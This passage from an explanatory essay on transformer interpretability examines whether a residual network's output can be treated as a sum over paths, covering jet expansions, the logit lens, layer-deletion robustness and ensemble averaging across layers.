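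Redwood Research reports further ways a false hypothesis can pass the test. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, swapping activations can't show which of them a component detects. A hypothesis can also leave out a component that hurts the model's performance. The scrubbed model may then perform better, which makes the hypothesis look more accurate than it is.

The tests reject many explanations. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, wrote in a later review that the method makes explanations look bad, in his opinion "because they actually are unimpressive". He called these negative results the project's main contribution and said they led the team to give up interpretability research within months.

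So the argument shows that one can attribute outputs without the ensemble finding. But the component sum gives one number per component and none per path, and any finer attribution depends on which intervention the researcher chooses. Resilience also still matters for interpreting the results, because a researcher who knows that a network has redundant components has reason to look for other explanations that would pass the same test.

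### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations on six questions:

- **Is the output a sum over paths?** A sum of separately computed path terms that nearly matches the output would favour the separate-paths view, while a large remainder would favour the intervention view, which needs only the component sum.
- **Do language models tolerate deleted layers as image networks do?** If they do, the separate-paths and redundancy views keep their starting point, and if they don't, only the intervention view is unaffected.
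- **Do other components stay the same when one is removed?** Unchanged outputs would favour the separate-paths view, and outputs that change to make up for the loss would favour the redundancy view.
- **Do attention patterns stay the same when an earlier component changes?** Stable patterns would let us score paths separately, while shifting patterns would mean that a path's route depends on other paths and that we have to intervene to learn its effect.
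- **Does the normalization factor stay nearly constant?** The separate-paths view gains if removing a component hardly changes the factor, and the intervention view gains if the removal rescales every other contribution.
- **Do path scores predict the results of interventions?** Accurate predictions for several paths removed together would favour the separate-paths view, failures concentrated among interchangeable components would favour the redundancy view, and widespread failures would favour the intervention view's policy of testing each claim directly.

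## Is the output a sum over paths?

The separate-paths view begins with the claim that a network's output combines the outputs of its paths. This can mean at least four things, which are easy to confuse because they all come from expanding y = x + f(x). A network of two blocks that works on single numbers is enough to tell them apart. Let the input be y₀ = 1, and let

f₁(x) = 2x
f₂(x) = max(0, x − 2)

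The first block passes on y₁ = 1 + 2 = 3. Since f₂(3) = 1, the network's output is 3 + 1 = 4. The slopes of f₁ and f₂ at their respective inputs are J₁ = 2 and J₂ = 1.

| Expansion | Formula for two blocks | Terms for n blocks | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component sum | y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) | n + 1 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Unraveled tree | y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) | n + 1, containing 2ⁿ copies of the input | 1 + 2 + f₂(1 + 2) = 4 |
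| Sum of separate paths | y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀)) | 2ⁿ | 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 3 |
| Gradient expansion | 1 + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁ | 2ⁿ | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6 |

The component sum and the tree are exact for any blocks, but the tree isn't a sum over paths because it has an addition inside f₂.

The block f₂ responds only to values above 2, so it responds to 1 + 2 but not to 1 or 2 alone. The sum of separate paths gets the wrong answer because it applies f₂ to 1 and 2 separately, then adds the results.

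The sum over separate paths can also overcount a block's contribution. Suppose a block adds the same constant c whatever its input. The network adds c once, but the sum counts it once for every path through that block, which is 2⁵³ times in a 54-block network. The sum is guaranteed to be right only if the blocks are linear, meaning that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b).

The gradient expansion is also exact, but it describes how fast the output changes with the input. If we raise the input from 1 to 1.01, the output rises by 0.06, and the four terms divide this rise among the four paths. The path lengths that Veit and colleagues measured relate to these gradient terms, not to shares of the output. In the example, the path through f₂ alone contributes a sixth of the gradient, although f₂ outputs 0 when it receives only the original input.

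Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, the successor to their 2024 paper on jet expansions, writing that the 2016 gradient paths "are not independent computational input-output paths through the nonlinear network". Their 2024 paper even describes the number of paths in the unrolled forward pass as growing linearly with depth, which is true if one counts the terms of the component sum.

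### Making the sum exact for one input

We can recover the missing 1 by replacing f₂ with its tangent at 3, the input it actually received. Near 3, f₂(x) = x − 2, so its output is 1 from the original input, plus 2 from f₁, minus 2. The path contributions are now 1, 2, 1 and 2. Adding the constant −2, which belongs to no path, gives a total of 4.

These contributions hold only while f₂ receives more than 2. If the input falls to 0.6, f₂ receives 1.8 and outputs 0, so the network outputs 1.8, while the tangent formula gives 1.6. If we delete f₁ instead, the formula gives 0, but the network outputs 1.

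A similar method works on full-size language models. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* uses the fact that each operation in a transformer decoder can be written as A(x) · x, where the multiplier A(x) depends on the input. These operations include attention, normalization and gated activations (the nonlinear step in many MLP layers). Freezing every multiplier at its value for one input makes the model linear, and the linear version reproduced the output embedding with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The sum over paths is exact in a linear system, so an exact 2ⁿ-term expansion exists for any one input.

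Another way to split the output is to write f₂ as a multiplier times its input. Then f₂(3) = ⅓ × 3, so the path through f₂ alone contributes ⅓ and the path through both blocks contributes ⅔ instead of 2. The total is again exactly 4. The two methods agree in networks built only from ReLUs (the function max(0, x)) and linear layers without added constants. A comment on the LessWrong post *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that in such networks the gradient reconstructs the output exactly for a given input. In the example, the −2 inside f₂ prevents this.

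### A forum post and its correction

*The Residual Expansion*, the LessWrong post that asked readers whether its framework was flawed, did contain this mistake. It treated a transformer layer as

(MLP + Id) ∘ (Attn + Id)

where Id is the skip connection and ∘ means applying the left-hand function to the result of the right-hand one. It then multiplied out the brackets as if these were numbers, giving MLP∘Attn + MLP + Attn + Id.

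One reader, Joseph Miller, at first thought this matched an established way of redrawing transformers. Another, Oliver Daniels-Koch, said that the output before the final normalization would then be the sum of all the paths. That prompted Miller to reread the post, and he realised that the expansion was wrong because an MLP layer is nonlinear, so applying it to a sum is different from applying it to each part and adding the results. The post now has a note acknowledging that the maths was wrong and crediting Miller.

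Miller added that the tree and the component sum both remain valid. Someone who replied in the thread was somewhat disappointed with the tree, because "ensemble" suggests independent members, but removing one path in the tree can change what an overlapping path computes.

Another commenter suggested that the deviations from linearity might be small, because people can often merge two trained models by averaging their weights, but conceded that people often prefer subtler methods. Even if each block is nearly linear, the sum of separate paths can be badly wrong. For example, a tiny constant in a late block departs only slightly from linearity, but the sum counts it an enormous number of times.

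### The Residual Expansion Theorem

Dherin and Munn proved a result with a similar name, the Residual Expansion Theorem, which avoids this mistake. They multiply each block's output by a number λ, so a block computes z + λF(z). For a tower of n blocks that receives z, they show that the output is

z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z) Fᵢ(z) + O(λ³)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of blocks with i before j. The terms in λ are n one-block models, each applied directly to z. The terms in λ² involve two blocks, but they don't feed the output of Fᵢ into Fⱼ. They multiply it by Fⱼ′(z), the derivative of the later block at the tower's original input. Dherin and Munn call terms beyond λ² "significantly harder to describe and interpret", since these involve higher derivatives too.

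They present the theorem as an explicit formula that verifies the ensemble view. The theorem does show that a residual network resembles a sum of shallow models when λ is small. But O(λ³) only describes how quickly the remaining error shrinks as λ approaches zero. It doesn't give the size of the error at any particular λ, including λ = 1, the value in an ordinary transformer.

In the example, the first three orders give 1 + (2 + 0) + (0 × 2) = 3, the same wrong answer as before. Adding more orders doesn't help, because f₂ is flat around 1 and all its derivatives there are zero. For a general λ the network's output is

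1 + 2λ + λ · max(0, 2λ − 1)

and the expansion gives 1 + 2λ. This is exact up to λ = ½, where f₂ begins to respond, but from there on the expansion misses everything f₂ adds. A smooth block wouldn't have such an abrupt bend, but its derivatives at z can still be a poor guide to its behaviour at the quite different value it receives.

Dherin and Munn use the theorem mainly to explain why deep residual networks need normalization. The number of terms grows so quickly with depth that the output can explode unless its size is controlled. They propose using a small λ instead of normalization. On CIFAR-10, a 100-layer network without normalization couldn't be trained at λ = 1, but it reached 87.5% accuracy with λ = 1/n and 89.0% with λ = 1/√n, the same as a network with normalization. At 1,000 layers, accuracy was 81.5% with λ = 1/n and 86.8% with λ = 1/√n.

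The written-out terms may matter least at the better setting, λ = 1/√n. Suppose all terms are equally large before scaling and point the same way, so that order k contributes C(n, k) × λᵏ. In a 100-block network, orders 0 to 2 then supply 92% of the total with λ = 1/n, but only 0.4% with λ = 1/√n. Real terms differ in size and partly cancel, so these figures aren't estimates for a trained network, but they are a reason not to assume that the remainder is small. Dherin and Munn suspect that 1/n suppresses the higher orders too much. They leave transformers to future work.

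### How jet expansions work

Dherin and Munn expand every block around the same point. Jet expansions let the user choose several points, called centres, and combine the results. A jet of order 0 replaces a function with its value at the centre. A jet of order 1 replaces it with its tangent there, and higher orders add more terms of the Taylor series.

The example also illustrates the first-order version if the input is changed to 1.1, since an input of 1 would put a centre exactly where f₂ bends. With an input of 1.1, f₁ outputs 2.2, and f₂ receives 3.3 and outputs 1.3.

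1. Choose the centres. To separate the two paths into f₂, we use what each path brings: 1.1 from the skip connection and 2.2 from f₁.
2. Take the tangent to f₂ at each centre and evaluate it at 3.3, the value f₂ really received. The tangent at 1.1 gives 0, and the tangent at 2.2 gives 0.2 + 1.1 = 1.3.
3. Average the two results with weights that add up to 1. Equal weights give 0.65, and putting all the weight on the second centre gives 1.3.
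4. Record what is missing from f₂'s true output as the remainder. It is 0.65 with equal weights and 0 with all the weight on the second centre.

Averaging makes sense because both tangents estimate the same number, f₂(3.3). The same procedure applies at every block of a full model. The pieces produced at one block are the centres for the next, and the last expansion covers the final normalization and unembedding. Two blocks give four paths, and n blocks give 2ⁿ.

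The path terms and the remainder always add up to the model's output, because the remainder is defined as whatever the path terms leave out. This equation alone is therefore not evidence that the output is a sum over paths. Chen and colleagues say that jet expansions rewrite a computation and don't aim to approximate it, and that the remainder generally doesn't vanish at higher orders. In the example, the jet centred at 1.1 gives 0 at every order.

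Residual networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs provably have exact first-order expansions, but the weights on the centres may have to change with the input. With an input of 1.1, the expansion is exact only if the second centre gets all the weight.

At other inputs the weights make no difference to the total, which is a bigger problem for attribution. If the input is 3, f₁ outputs 6, and f₂ receives 9 and outputs 7. The tangent at 3 gives 1 + 6 = 7, and the tangent at 6 gives 4 + 3 = 7, so any weights reproduce f₂'s output with no remainder. The expansion is exact, but it doesn't determine the credit for each path, because we could assign the whole 7 to the path through f₂ alone, or to the path through both blocks, or divide it in any proportion. Chen and colleagues point out that linear networks also have zero remainder for every choice of weights.

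### The logit lens and the evidence from language models

The logit lens is a popular way to inspect a language model partway through its computation. It applies the final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier layer, as though the remaining layers added nothing. Chen and colleagues show that this is the simplest jet expansion of the model's last step. The expansion has order 0 and its only centre is h, the stream after the chosen layer, so everything the later layers do is in the remainder.

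They then tried higher orders. On the phrase "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer", the ordinary logit lens produced "Supporters" at every position in the first 20 of GPT-Neo 2.7B's 32 layers. The first-order version matched five of the model's eight final predictions from the first layer onward. Chen and colleagues suggest that higher orders may capture the indirect influence of early layers.

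There is a simpler explanation. The first-order jet is a tangent at h, but one evaluates it at the final residual stream z. With RMSNorm, what it passes to the unembedding works out to

(z − c · h) / σ(h)

where c is a number. The formula contains the final stream itself, so it has access to everything the later layers wrote. A good match at the first layer doesn't show that the first layer had already settled on the answer.

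Anthropic introduced a newer, related method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), it measures an activation's effect on later outputs, averaged over many contexts. The average describes what an activation tends to do, whereas the frozen multipliers above describe one input exactly.

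The main evidence that jet expansions resemble real models comes from comparing their logits with the models' own. Chen and colleagues measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. Averaged over 100 sentences, the similarities for GPT-2, GPT-2 large and GPT-Neo 2.7B were mostly between 0.85 and 1. In the GPT-Neo example, an expansion with one term per layer scored 0.993 and predicted the same top token as the model at all eight positions.

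These figures don't support a sum over 2ⁿ paths, because both kinds of lens expand only the last step. The lens with one term per layer uses each layer's output from the intact model, computed from everything before it. This is essentially the component sum with an approximation to the final normalization, and it doesn't divide a layer's output among the paths leading into that layer.

Cosine similarity is also a lenient measure. If two possible next tokens have logits of 100 and 101, swapping the logits changes the prediction, but the cosine similarity between the original and swapped pairs is still 0.99995. Chen and colleagues chose it because the size of the logits varies between inputs. They also used gradient descent to fit many of the weights to the input being explained, which makes a close match easier to obtain. Higher orders didn't always help, and they left out one second-order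 result for GPT-2 large because its similarity was low.

They also tested individual paths that run from the embedding through one MLP layer to the unembedding. Such a path depends on a single token, so they could run it for the entire vocabulary and see which next tokens it favoured. In the language model OLMo-7B, the path through one early MLP layer favoured the ending "-ing", and removing that layer lowered the logit for "-ing" by 0.58. Removing a layer with the same apparent role in Llama-2-7B lowered it by 14.61. They did the same for attention heads in OLMo-7B and reported four drops, ranging from 0.0001 to 0.157.

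The logit fell every time, so the short paths seem to give useful hints about what a layer does. But removing a layer removes every path through it, so a drop of 14.61 could come mostly from longer paths. The results also cover only the layers and heads that the method had already picked out. Chen and colleagues expect large remainders for these paths, because a model does much more than predict from the current token. In the 2024 version, they attribute the uneven drops to overdetermination and to having looked at only some of the paths.

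### When the skip connection mixes several streams

All these expansions assume that the skip connection passes the stream on unchanged. That isn't true of models with several parallel streams, a design that *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) traces to the hyper-connections of 2024. As *mHC* sets out the design, each block computes

X′ = H X + b f(a X)

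where X holds the streams as rows. The weights a combine the streams into one input for the block, b distributes the block's output over the streams, and the matrix H mixes the streams with one another. With one stream and all the weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual block.

Unrolling the formula over n blocks gives

Xₙ = Hₙ⋯H₁X₀ + Σ Hₙ⋯Hᵢ₊₁ bᵢ fᵢ(aᵢXᵢ₋₁)

The output is still a sum over components, with one term for the input and one for each block. But every later mixing matrix now multiplies a component's output, and can strengthen it, weaken it or move it to another stream. A path also has to specify which stream it follows between blocks.

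The weights usually also depend on the input. *mHC* describes the original design as computing part of each weight from the normalized streams. In the mHC-lite variant, as summarised in *cmHC* (2026), a softmax of the streams determines H. Changing an early component can therefore alter how much of a later component's output reaches the end, even if that output is unchanged. To measure direct effects, a researcher has to freeze the mixing matrices as well as the final normalization factor.

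The original design put no limit on the mixing. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the product of the matrices could amplify a signal up to about 3,000 times. DeepSeek's mHC prevents this by requiring each matrix to have no negative entries and rows and columns that each add up to 1. This also helps with attribution, because such mixing preserves the average of the streams. If a model averaged its streams at the end, later mixing would not change a component's direct contribution. But *mHC-SSM* (2026), which adapts the design to a different kind of language model, combines the final streams with learned weights, so a contribution's effect depends on which stream it ends up in.

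In practice, the streams may mix only slightly. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) examined trained models of three constrained designs, including mHC and mHC-lite, and found that their mixing matrices had stayed close to the identity matrix, which leaves the streams unmixed. Even slight mixing can add up over many blocks. If each of 64 blocks kept 99% of a stream in place, only 53% would remain in place through all of them.

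Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. They trained a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters and froze its mixing matrices. They then set two streams to zero, restored one, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. For one pair, restoring one stream repaired 75% of the damage on average, and restoring the other repaired 81%. They interpret this as redundancy.

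Recovery rates like these don't by themselves show that the streams duplicate each other, because streams whose contributions simply add could produce similar rates. The experiment measures damage by KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If two streams contributed equally, restoring one would halve the change in the logits and cut the damage to about a quarter, a 75% recovery. This comparison is only rough, since some of the changes in the experiment weren't small.

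## Do language models tolerate deleted layers in the same way?

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the deletion experiment on a language model, as far as they knew for the first time. They took Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 transformer layers, and replaced one layer at a time with its skip connection, so each deletion removed two residual blocks. They measured the loss on ordinary text, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer raised the loss almost imperceptibly.

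They also repeated Jastrzębski and colleagues' test of whether each layer's output points against the gradient, as the refinement account predicts. At every layer, it did so at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with cosine similarities no larger than 0.05, but these vectors have over eight million entries, and random vectors of that length almost never have a similarity near 0.05. So both the evidence for refinement and the tolerance of deletion extend to transformers.

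### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the test to four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They deleted each layer in turn and, separately, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. In the 2025 version of the paper, the models kept 72–95% of their original next-token accuracy. The damage was worst at the first and last layers. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading them over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had the same effect on some models, but not on the GPT-2 models.

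Lad and colleagues think the first layer is an extension of the embedding, converting each token's vector into a form the other layers can use. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one of them, so a layer was still useful in the wrong position.

Losing 5–28% of accuracy is worse than the result in Veit and colleagues' image network, where deleting most single blocks made no noticeable difference. But the language model test was harder, because each deletion removed two blocks from models with as few as 12 layers. The right token also had to outscore about 50,000 others, compared with nine other classes for the image network.

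Lad and colleagues attribute the tolerance partly to ensembling, citing Veit and colleagues. As evidence, they point to MLP neurons, common in the later layers, that raise or lower the logits of particular tokens. They trained simple classifiers to predict from these neurons whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers using several neurons did better than those using one, and sometimes better than the model itself. This is weak evidence, because extra inputs nearly always help a classifier, and the model may not combine the neurons as the classifiers do.

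Another of their experiments favours refinement, for the same reason as Jastrzębski and colleagues' test with a repeated block. Running a group of five layers twice made the model's predictions more confident when the group came from the second half of the model. Repeating layers 80–90% of the way through the model also improved scores on standard tests.

### How much of their depth models use

If deleting a layer does little harm, models may not use all their layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts investigated this by skipping layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems and measuring how much the outputs of later layers changed. Those outputs changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, but little when it was in the second. Late layers still mattered about as much as early ones for the model's predictions.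 Csordás and colleagues conclude that late layers do "important, but independent, computations" that adjust the probabilities for the current token. Apart from a few at the very top, these layers had hardly any effect on later tokens.

The late layers of Llama are the closest thing in a language model to the members of an ensemble, since each contributes to the answer without much affecting the others. However, small changes in many later layers can add up. These layers also aren't redundant, since skipping them made a difference.

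Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder problems use more layers. They compared maths problems of varying difficulty and questions requiring different numbers of facts, with 20 examples at each level. They also tried to predict the residual stream of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from that of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as though the deeper model spread the same computation over more layers.

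Hu, Zhou and Zhang extended this work in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025). "Effective depth" is roughly the point at which a model stops building new features and starts adjusting its prediction. They located it in three ways:

- **Direction:** the layer where outputs switch from opposing the stream's current direction to reinforcing it.
- **Divergence:** the layer where the logit lens's divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum.
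- **Overlap:** the layer where the lens's top five tokens begin to overlap by more than 30% with the final top five.

On school maths problems, they obtained these effective depths as a share of all layers:

| Model | Direction | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 69% | 88% | 96% |
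| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73% | 92% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled 1.5B | 61% | 7% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled 32B | 67% | 88% | 92% |

The share changes little with model size, and it is no higher in the DeepSeek versions, which write long chains of reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that these versions reason better because they write more, not because they use more layers for each token. But the result depends heavily on the measure. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen has 27% of its layers left over by the first measure and only 5% by the last. The 7% in the table is an obvious anomaly, and they acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

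Gupta, Yeung and colleagues reached a different conclusion about difficulty in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025). They used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than three quarters of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed roughly 80% of these early guesses. Words like "the" and "of" reached the top ranks in earlier layers than nouns and verbs did, and the first token of a factual answer took more layers than the tokens after it.

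The two findings are compatible because Gupta and colleagues recorded when the eventual answer became readable, whereas Csordás and colleagues measured which layers had an effect. An easy word may be readable halfway through the network while the remaining layers keep adjusting its probability.

### Removing many layers

Pruning studies remove layers so that models take less compute to run. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov and colleagues delete layers that barely change the residual stream, then repair the model with a little extra training. According to a summary by Zyphra, an AI company, they could remove nearly half the layers of Llama-2-70B with little loss on multiple-choice tests. The extra training makes this result hard to use for attribution, because the remaining layers may have learned to partly compensate for the missing ones. The deleted layers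 may therefore still have contributed to the original model's answers.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2025), Sun, Pickett and colleagues tested pretrained models with some layers skipped, reordered or run in parallel. Csordás and colleagues report that all these studies found models robust on most tasks, with the notable exception of mathematics.

Researchers can also remove attention and MLP blocks separately. Lad and colleagues cite studies that removed a significant share of both attention heads and MLP components with minimal loss of accuracy. But the two kinds of block may not be equally dispensable. In Llama 3.1 70B, their outputs shrink relative to the residual stream about halfway through the model, and Csordás and colleagues found that attention outputs shrink the most.

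### When does a stack of layers count as an ensemble?

Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, apply a standard formula for ensembles to the outputs in the residual stream:

error of the average = average error of the members − diversity

All three quantities are averages of squared differences, and diversity measures how far the members are from their average. Suppose the right value is 10 and two layers output 6 and 12. Their average is 9, which has a squared error of 1. The individual outputs have squared errors of 16 and 4, which average 10. Each output is 3 away from their average, so the diversity is 9. Kamigaito and colleagues conclude that extra layers help only if they behave differently from the existing ones.

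The formula is true of any numbers, so it can't show that layers form an ensemble. If the layers output −90 and 108, the average is still 9 and the formula still holds (9,802 − 9,801 = 1), but neither layer is estimating the right value. Ensemble averaging requires that the layers do nearly the same job and that their errors are partly independent.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, test this stronger claim. They distinguish three ways in which a model could use its depth:

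- **Compositional assembly:** each layer builds more abstract features from those of the layer before. Simple inputs should need fewer layers, and a deeper model should have new kinds of layers at the end.
- **Procedural assembly:** the layers are small steps along a smooth path, like short straight lines that approximate a curve.
- **Ensemble averaging:** each layer makes its own noisy attempt at the same transformation, and the errors partly cancel.

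They first measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream, using about two million tokens of web text. In the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, which is consistent with the damage Lad and colleagues caused by removing layers at the ends. The middle layers each turned it by about 26 degrees. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. For the other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, the middle layers hardly turned the stream at all.

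Across Pythia models, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Compositional assembly doesn't predict this, because added layers would perform new computations and leave the existing layers unchanged. Results were broadly similar for Qwen 2.5 and OPT models.

### The depth exponent

Ensemble averaging and procedural assembly predict different benefits from extra depth. Suppose each of n layers supplies 1/n of the answer with an independent error of size s/n. The errors add up to about √n × s/n = s/√n. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss from these errors is proportional to 1/n, and doubling the depth halves it.

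On a smooth path, the error of each step shrinks as 1/n². The n errors then add up to about √n/n² = 1/n^1.5, and squaring this total gives 1/n³. Doubling the depth would cut this part of the loss to an eighth.

To find the exponent in real models, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

L = A/mᵃ + B/ℓᵇ + C/Dᶜ + L₀

where L is the loss, m the width of the residual stream, ℓ the number of layers, D the number of training tokens and L₀ the loss that no model could avoid. They used 203 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how performance improves with size. The depth exponent b came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, close to 1 and six standard errors below 3. It was 1.1 ± 0.2 when they left the first and last layers out of the count. The formula matched the measured losses to within 0.4% on average.

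The exponent is less certain than the close fit suggests. Wider Chinchilla models also tend to be deeper, which makes it hard to separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues say they based the formula on earlier work rather than deriving it from first principles. When they refitted it to 200 random resamples of the data, they got an exponent of 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02, which is oddly narrow compared with the original uncertainty of 0.3.

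### The teacher-student test

Liu and colleagues then built small residual networks without attention, where they could control what the layers had to learn. A fixed "teacher" network of 128 MLP blocks produced the target outputs, and "student" networks of 6 to 48 blocks learned to match them.

When all the teacher's blocks had the same weights, its residual stream followed a smooth path. The students' depth exponent started near 1 and approached 3 by the end of training, as procedural assembly predicts. When each teacher block had its own random weights, the path was jagged and the exponent stayed near 1. In that case, each student block turned the stream by a similar small angle, as in the language models. Liu and colleagues conclude that ensemble averaging probably causes the inverse depth scaling in language models.

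An exponent near 1 isn't conclusive, because students of the smooth teacher also had one when their training was incomplete, especially when the teacher gave nearly all the probability to a few outputs, which made learning slow. Language models are often trained on such targets, since many next tokens are almost certain. Liu and colleagues set this explanation aside because they are interested in fully trained models, but they don't show that the Chinchilla models were fully trained.

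Liu and colleagues also measured the angle between successive layers' outputs. In language models it was large, so one layer's output poorly predicts the direction of the next, whereas on a smooth path the two should nearly line up. But in the toy networks, the outputs were far from aligned even with the smooth teacher, though closer than with the jagged one. The angles are therefore evidence for averaging, but they don't rule out a smooth path. Liu and colleagues say they can't rigorously rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same scaling law and similar angles.

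Their other caveat, which matters more for attribution, is that layers may form groups that do different jobs, with averaging inside each group. To illustrate, they gave Pythia 12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored the original residual stream at one token position after one layer. This recovered the prediction at "Space Needle" for a range of earlier layers and at "downtown" for a range of later ones. They suggest that the earlier group retrieves facts about the landmark and the later one selects the city.

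Restoring the stream after a layer also restores everything the earlier layers wrote at that position. One layer could therefore have supplied the crucial information and the next few passed it on, so the fact that restoration worked at several layers for each position is not strong evidence of averaging. The illustration also uses a single prompt. Liu and colleagues tried five smaller Pythia models too, but these gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without the noise.

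### Where the tolerance runs out

Averaging explains why a model can lose one middle layer but not many. If 22 layers average their errors and we delete one, rescaling the rest to keep the total the same, the averaging error in the loss rises by about 5%, from s²/22 to s²/21. Deleting 11 doubles it. If the layers form groups, deleting a whole group could be much worse than deleting the same number of layers from across the model, because no remaining layers would perform that group's function.

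Gromov and colleagues' pruned models did well on multiple-choice questions but not on maths. Csordás and colleagues looked in Llama for evidence that each step of reasoning uses the result of an earlier layer, which would be the natural explanation, and found none. The length of the answers may be part of the reason, since a multiple-choice answer can be a single token and a written solution may need a hundred. If a pruned model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, and one wrong token spoils the solution, only 37% of its hundred-token solutions will be correct.

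A question about a particular fact may have only one acceptable answer, so a slightly worse guess is wrong. Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a factual answer emerges late, which suggests that such answers depend on layers that easier tokens could do without. This evidence is indirect, because knowing when an answer becomes readable doesn't tell us what would happen if the layers that produce it were deleted.

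A model that can spare a whole layer may still depend on a single dimension of its residual stream. Belrose and colleagues note that a few dimensions vary far more than the rest, and cite work by Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) in which removing such an outlier from the language model BERT drastically harmed performance. In Pythia 12B, two of these dimensions first appear in the fourth layer and dominate the variation in the stream from then on. Many layers read the same stream, so damage to one dimension can affect all of them. Some of the harm may come from zero ablation, since zeroing a dimension that normally has a large, nearly constant value is disruptive even if it carries no information about the prompt. Belrose and colleagues therefore used mean ablation in their own experiments.

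### How a behaviour can vanish without changing the average

Suppose a model has an average loss of 2.0000, and one token in every 10,000 requires a particular skill, such as recalling a rare name. The intact model assigns the correct token a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.105. Deleting a layer lowers that probability to 0.1% and raises the loss on that token to 6.908.

The loss increases by 6.803 on one token in 10,000, so the average loss rises by only 0.0007, to 2.0007. On a graph of loss against deleted layer, this layer would look irrelevant, although deleting it removes the skill. Deleting another layer might raise the loss on every token by 0.01. That layer would look about 15 times as important, even if deleting it never changed the model's top prediction.

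When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer, they recorded the largest change in each later layer's output over all positions and prompts, because a deep computation might need some layers only rarely. But a maximum over ten prompts can depend on one unusual token.

### Scoring one layer or a group

Ensemble averaging differs from the overdetermination behind the redundancy view. Suppose 20 layers each add 0.5 to the right token's lead over its nearest rival, for a total lead of 10. Deleting one layer leaves a lead of 9.5, so the prediction doesn't change. But the layer's contribution is missing from the logits, and the losses from deleting each layer separately add up to the 10 we would lose by deleting them all. Credit can therefore be divided among the layers without conflict, unlike in the case of two components that could each supply the whole answer. If Liu and colleagues are right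 about the middle layers, part of the tolerance is due to small outputs, as the NeurIPS referee suggested for image networks.

This helps with scoring layers but not paths. Liu and colleagues' ensemble has roughly as many members as the model has layers, not 2ⁿ, and each member's output can still depend on all the input it gets from earlier members.

Averaging also makes a single layer's score an unreliable description of what that layer generally does. Suppose each layer's contribution varies independently from prompt to prompt, following a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Any one layer then pushes against the right answer on 31% of prompts. The total for all 20 layers has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of √20, about 4.5, so it is negative on only 1.3% of prompts. With the normalization factor fixed, a layer's score on one prompt exactly records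 what the layer wrote. But much of what it wrote may be an error that the other layers cancelled, and the score is a poor guide to what the layer will do on the next prompt.

Scores for groups of similar layers should therefore be more stable. Interventions on groups may also work better. Liu and colleagues cite a model-editing study in which changing a fact across several layers gave better results than changing it in one. Choosing the groups is difficult, however, because the angle measurements don't show what any layer does. Adding up the scores of layers with different functions can hide their separate effects. Even a single layer can have a score of zero because some of its neurons raise a token's logit by 3 and others lower it by 3.

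## Do other components stay the same when one is removed?

If we remove one model from an ordinary ensemble of ten, the other nine make the same predictions as before. The separate-paths view requires a transformer's components to behave similarly. But every later layer reads the stream that the removed component wrote to, so the outputs of those layers may change.

A prediction can survive the removal of a component in two ways. Suppose the correct token's logit is 3 higher than the next highest, and one head supplies 1 of the 3. In passive redundancy, the other components write exactly what they wrote before, so removing the head reduces the lead to 2, which is still enough. In active compensation, later components change their outputs to make up for the loss, so the lead might fall only to 2.7.

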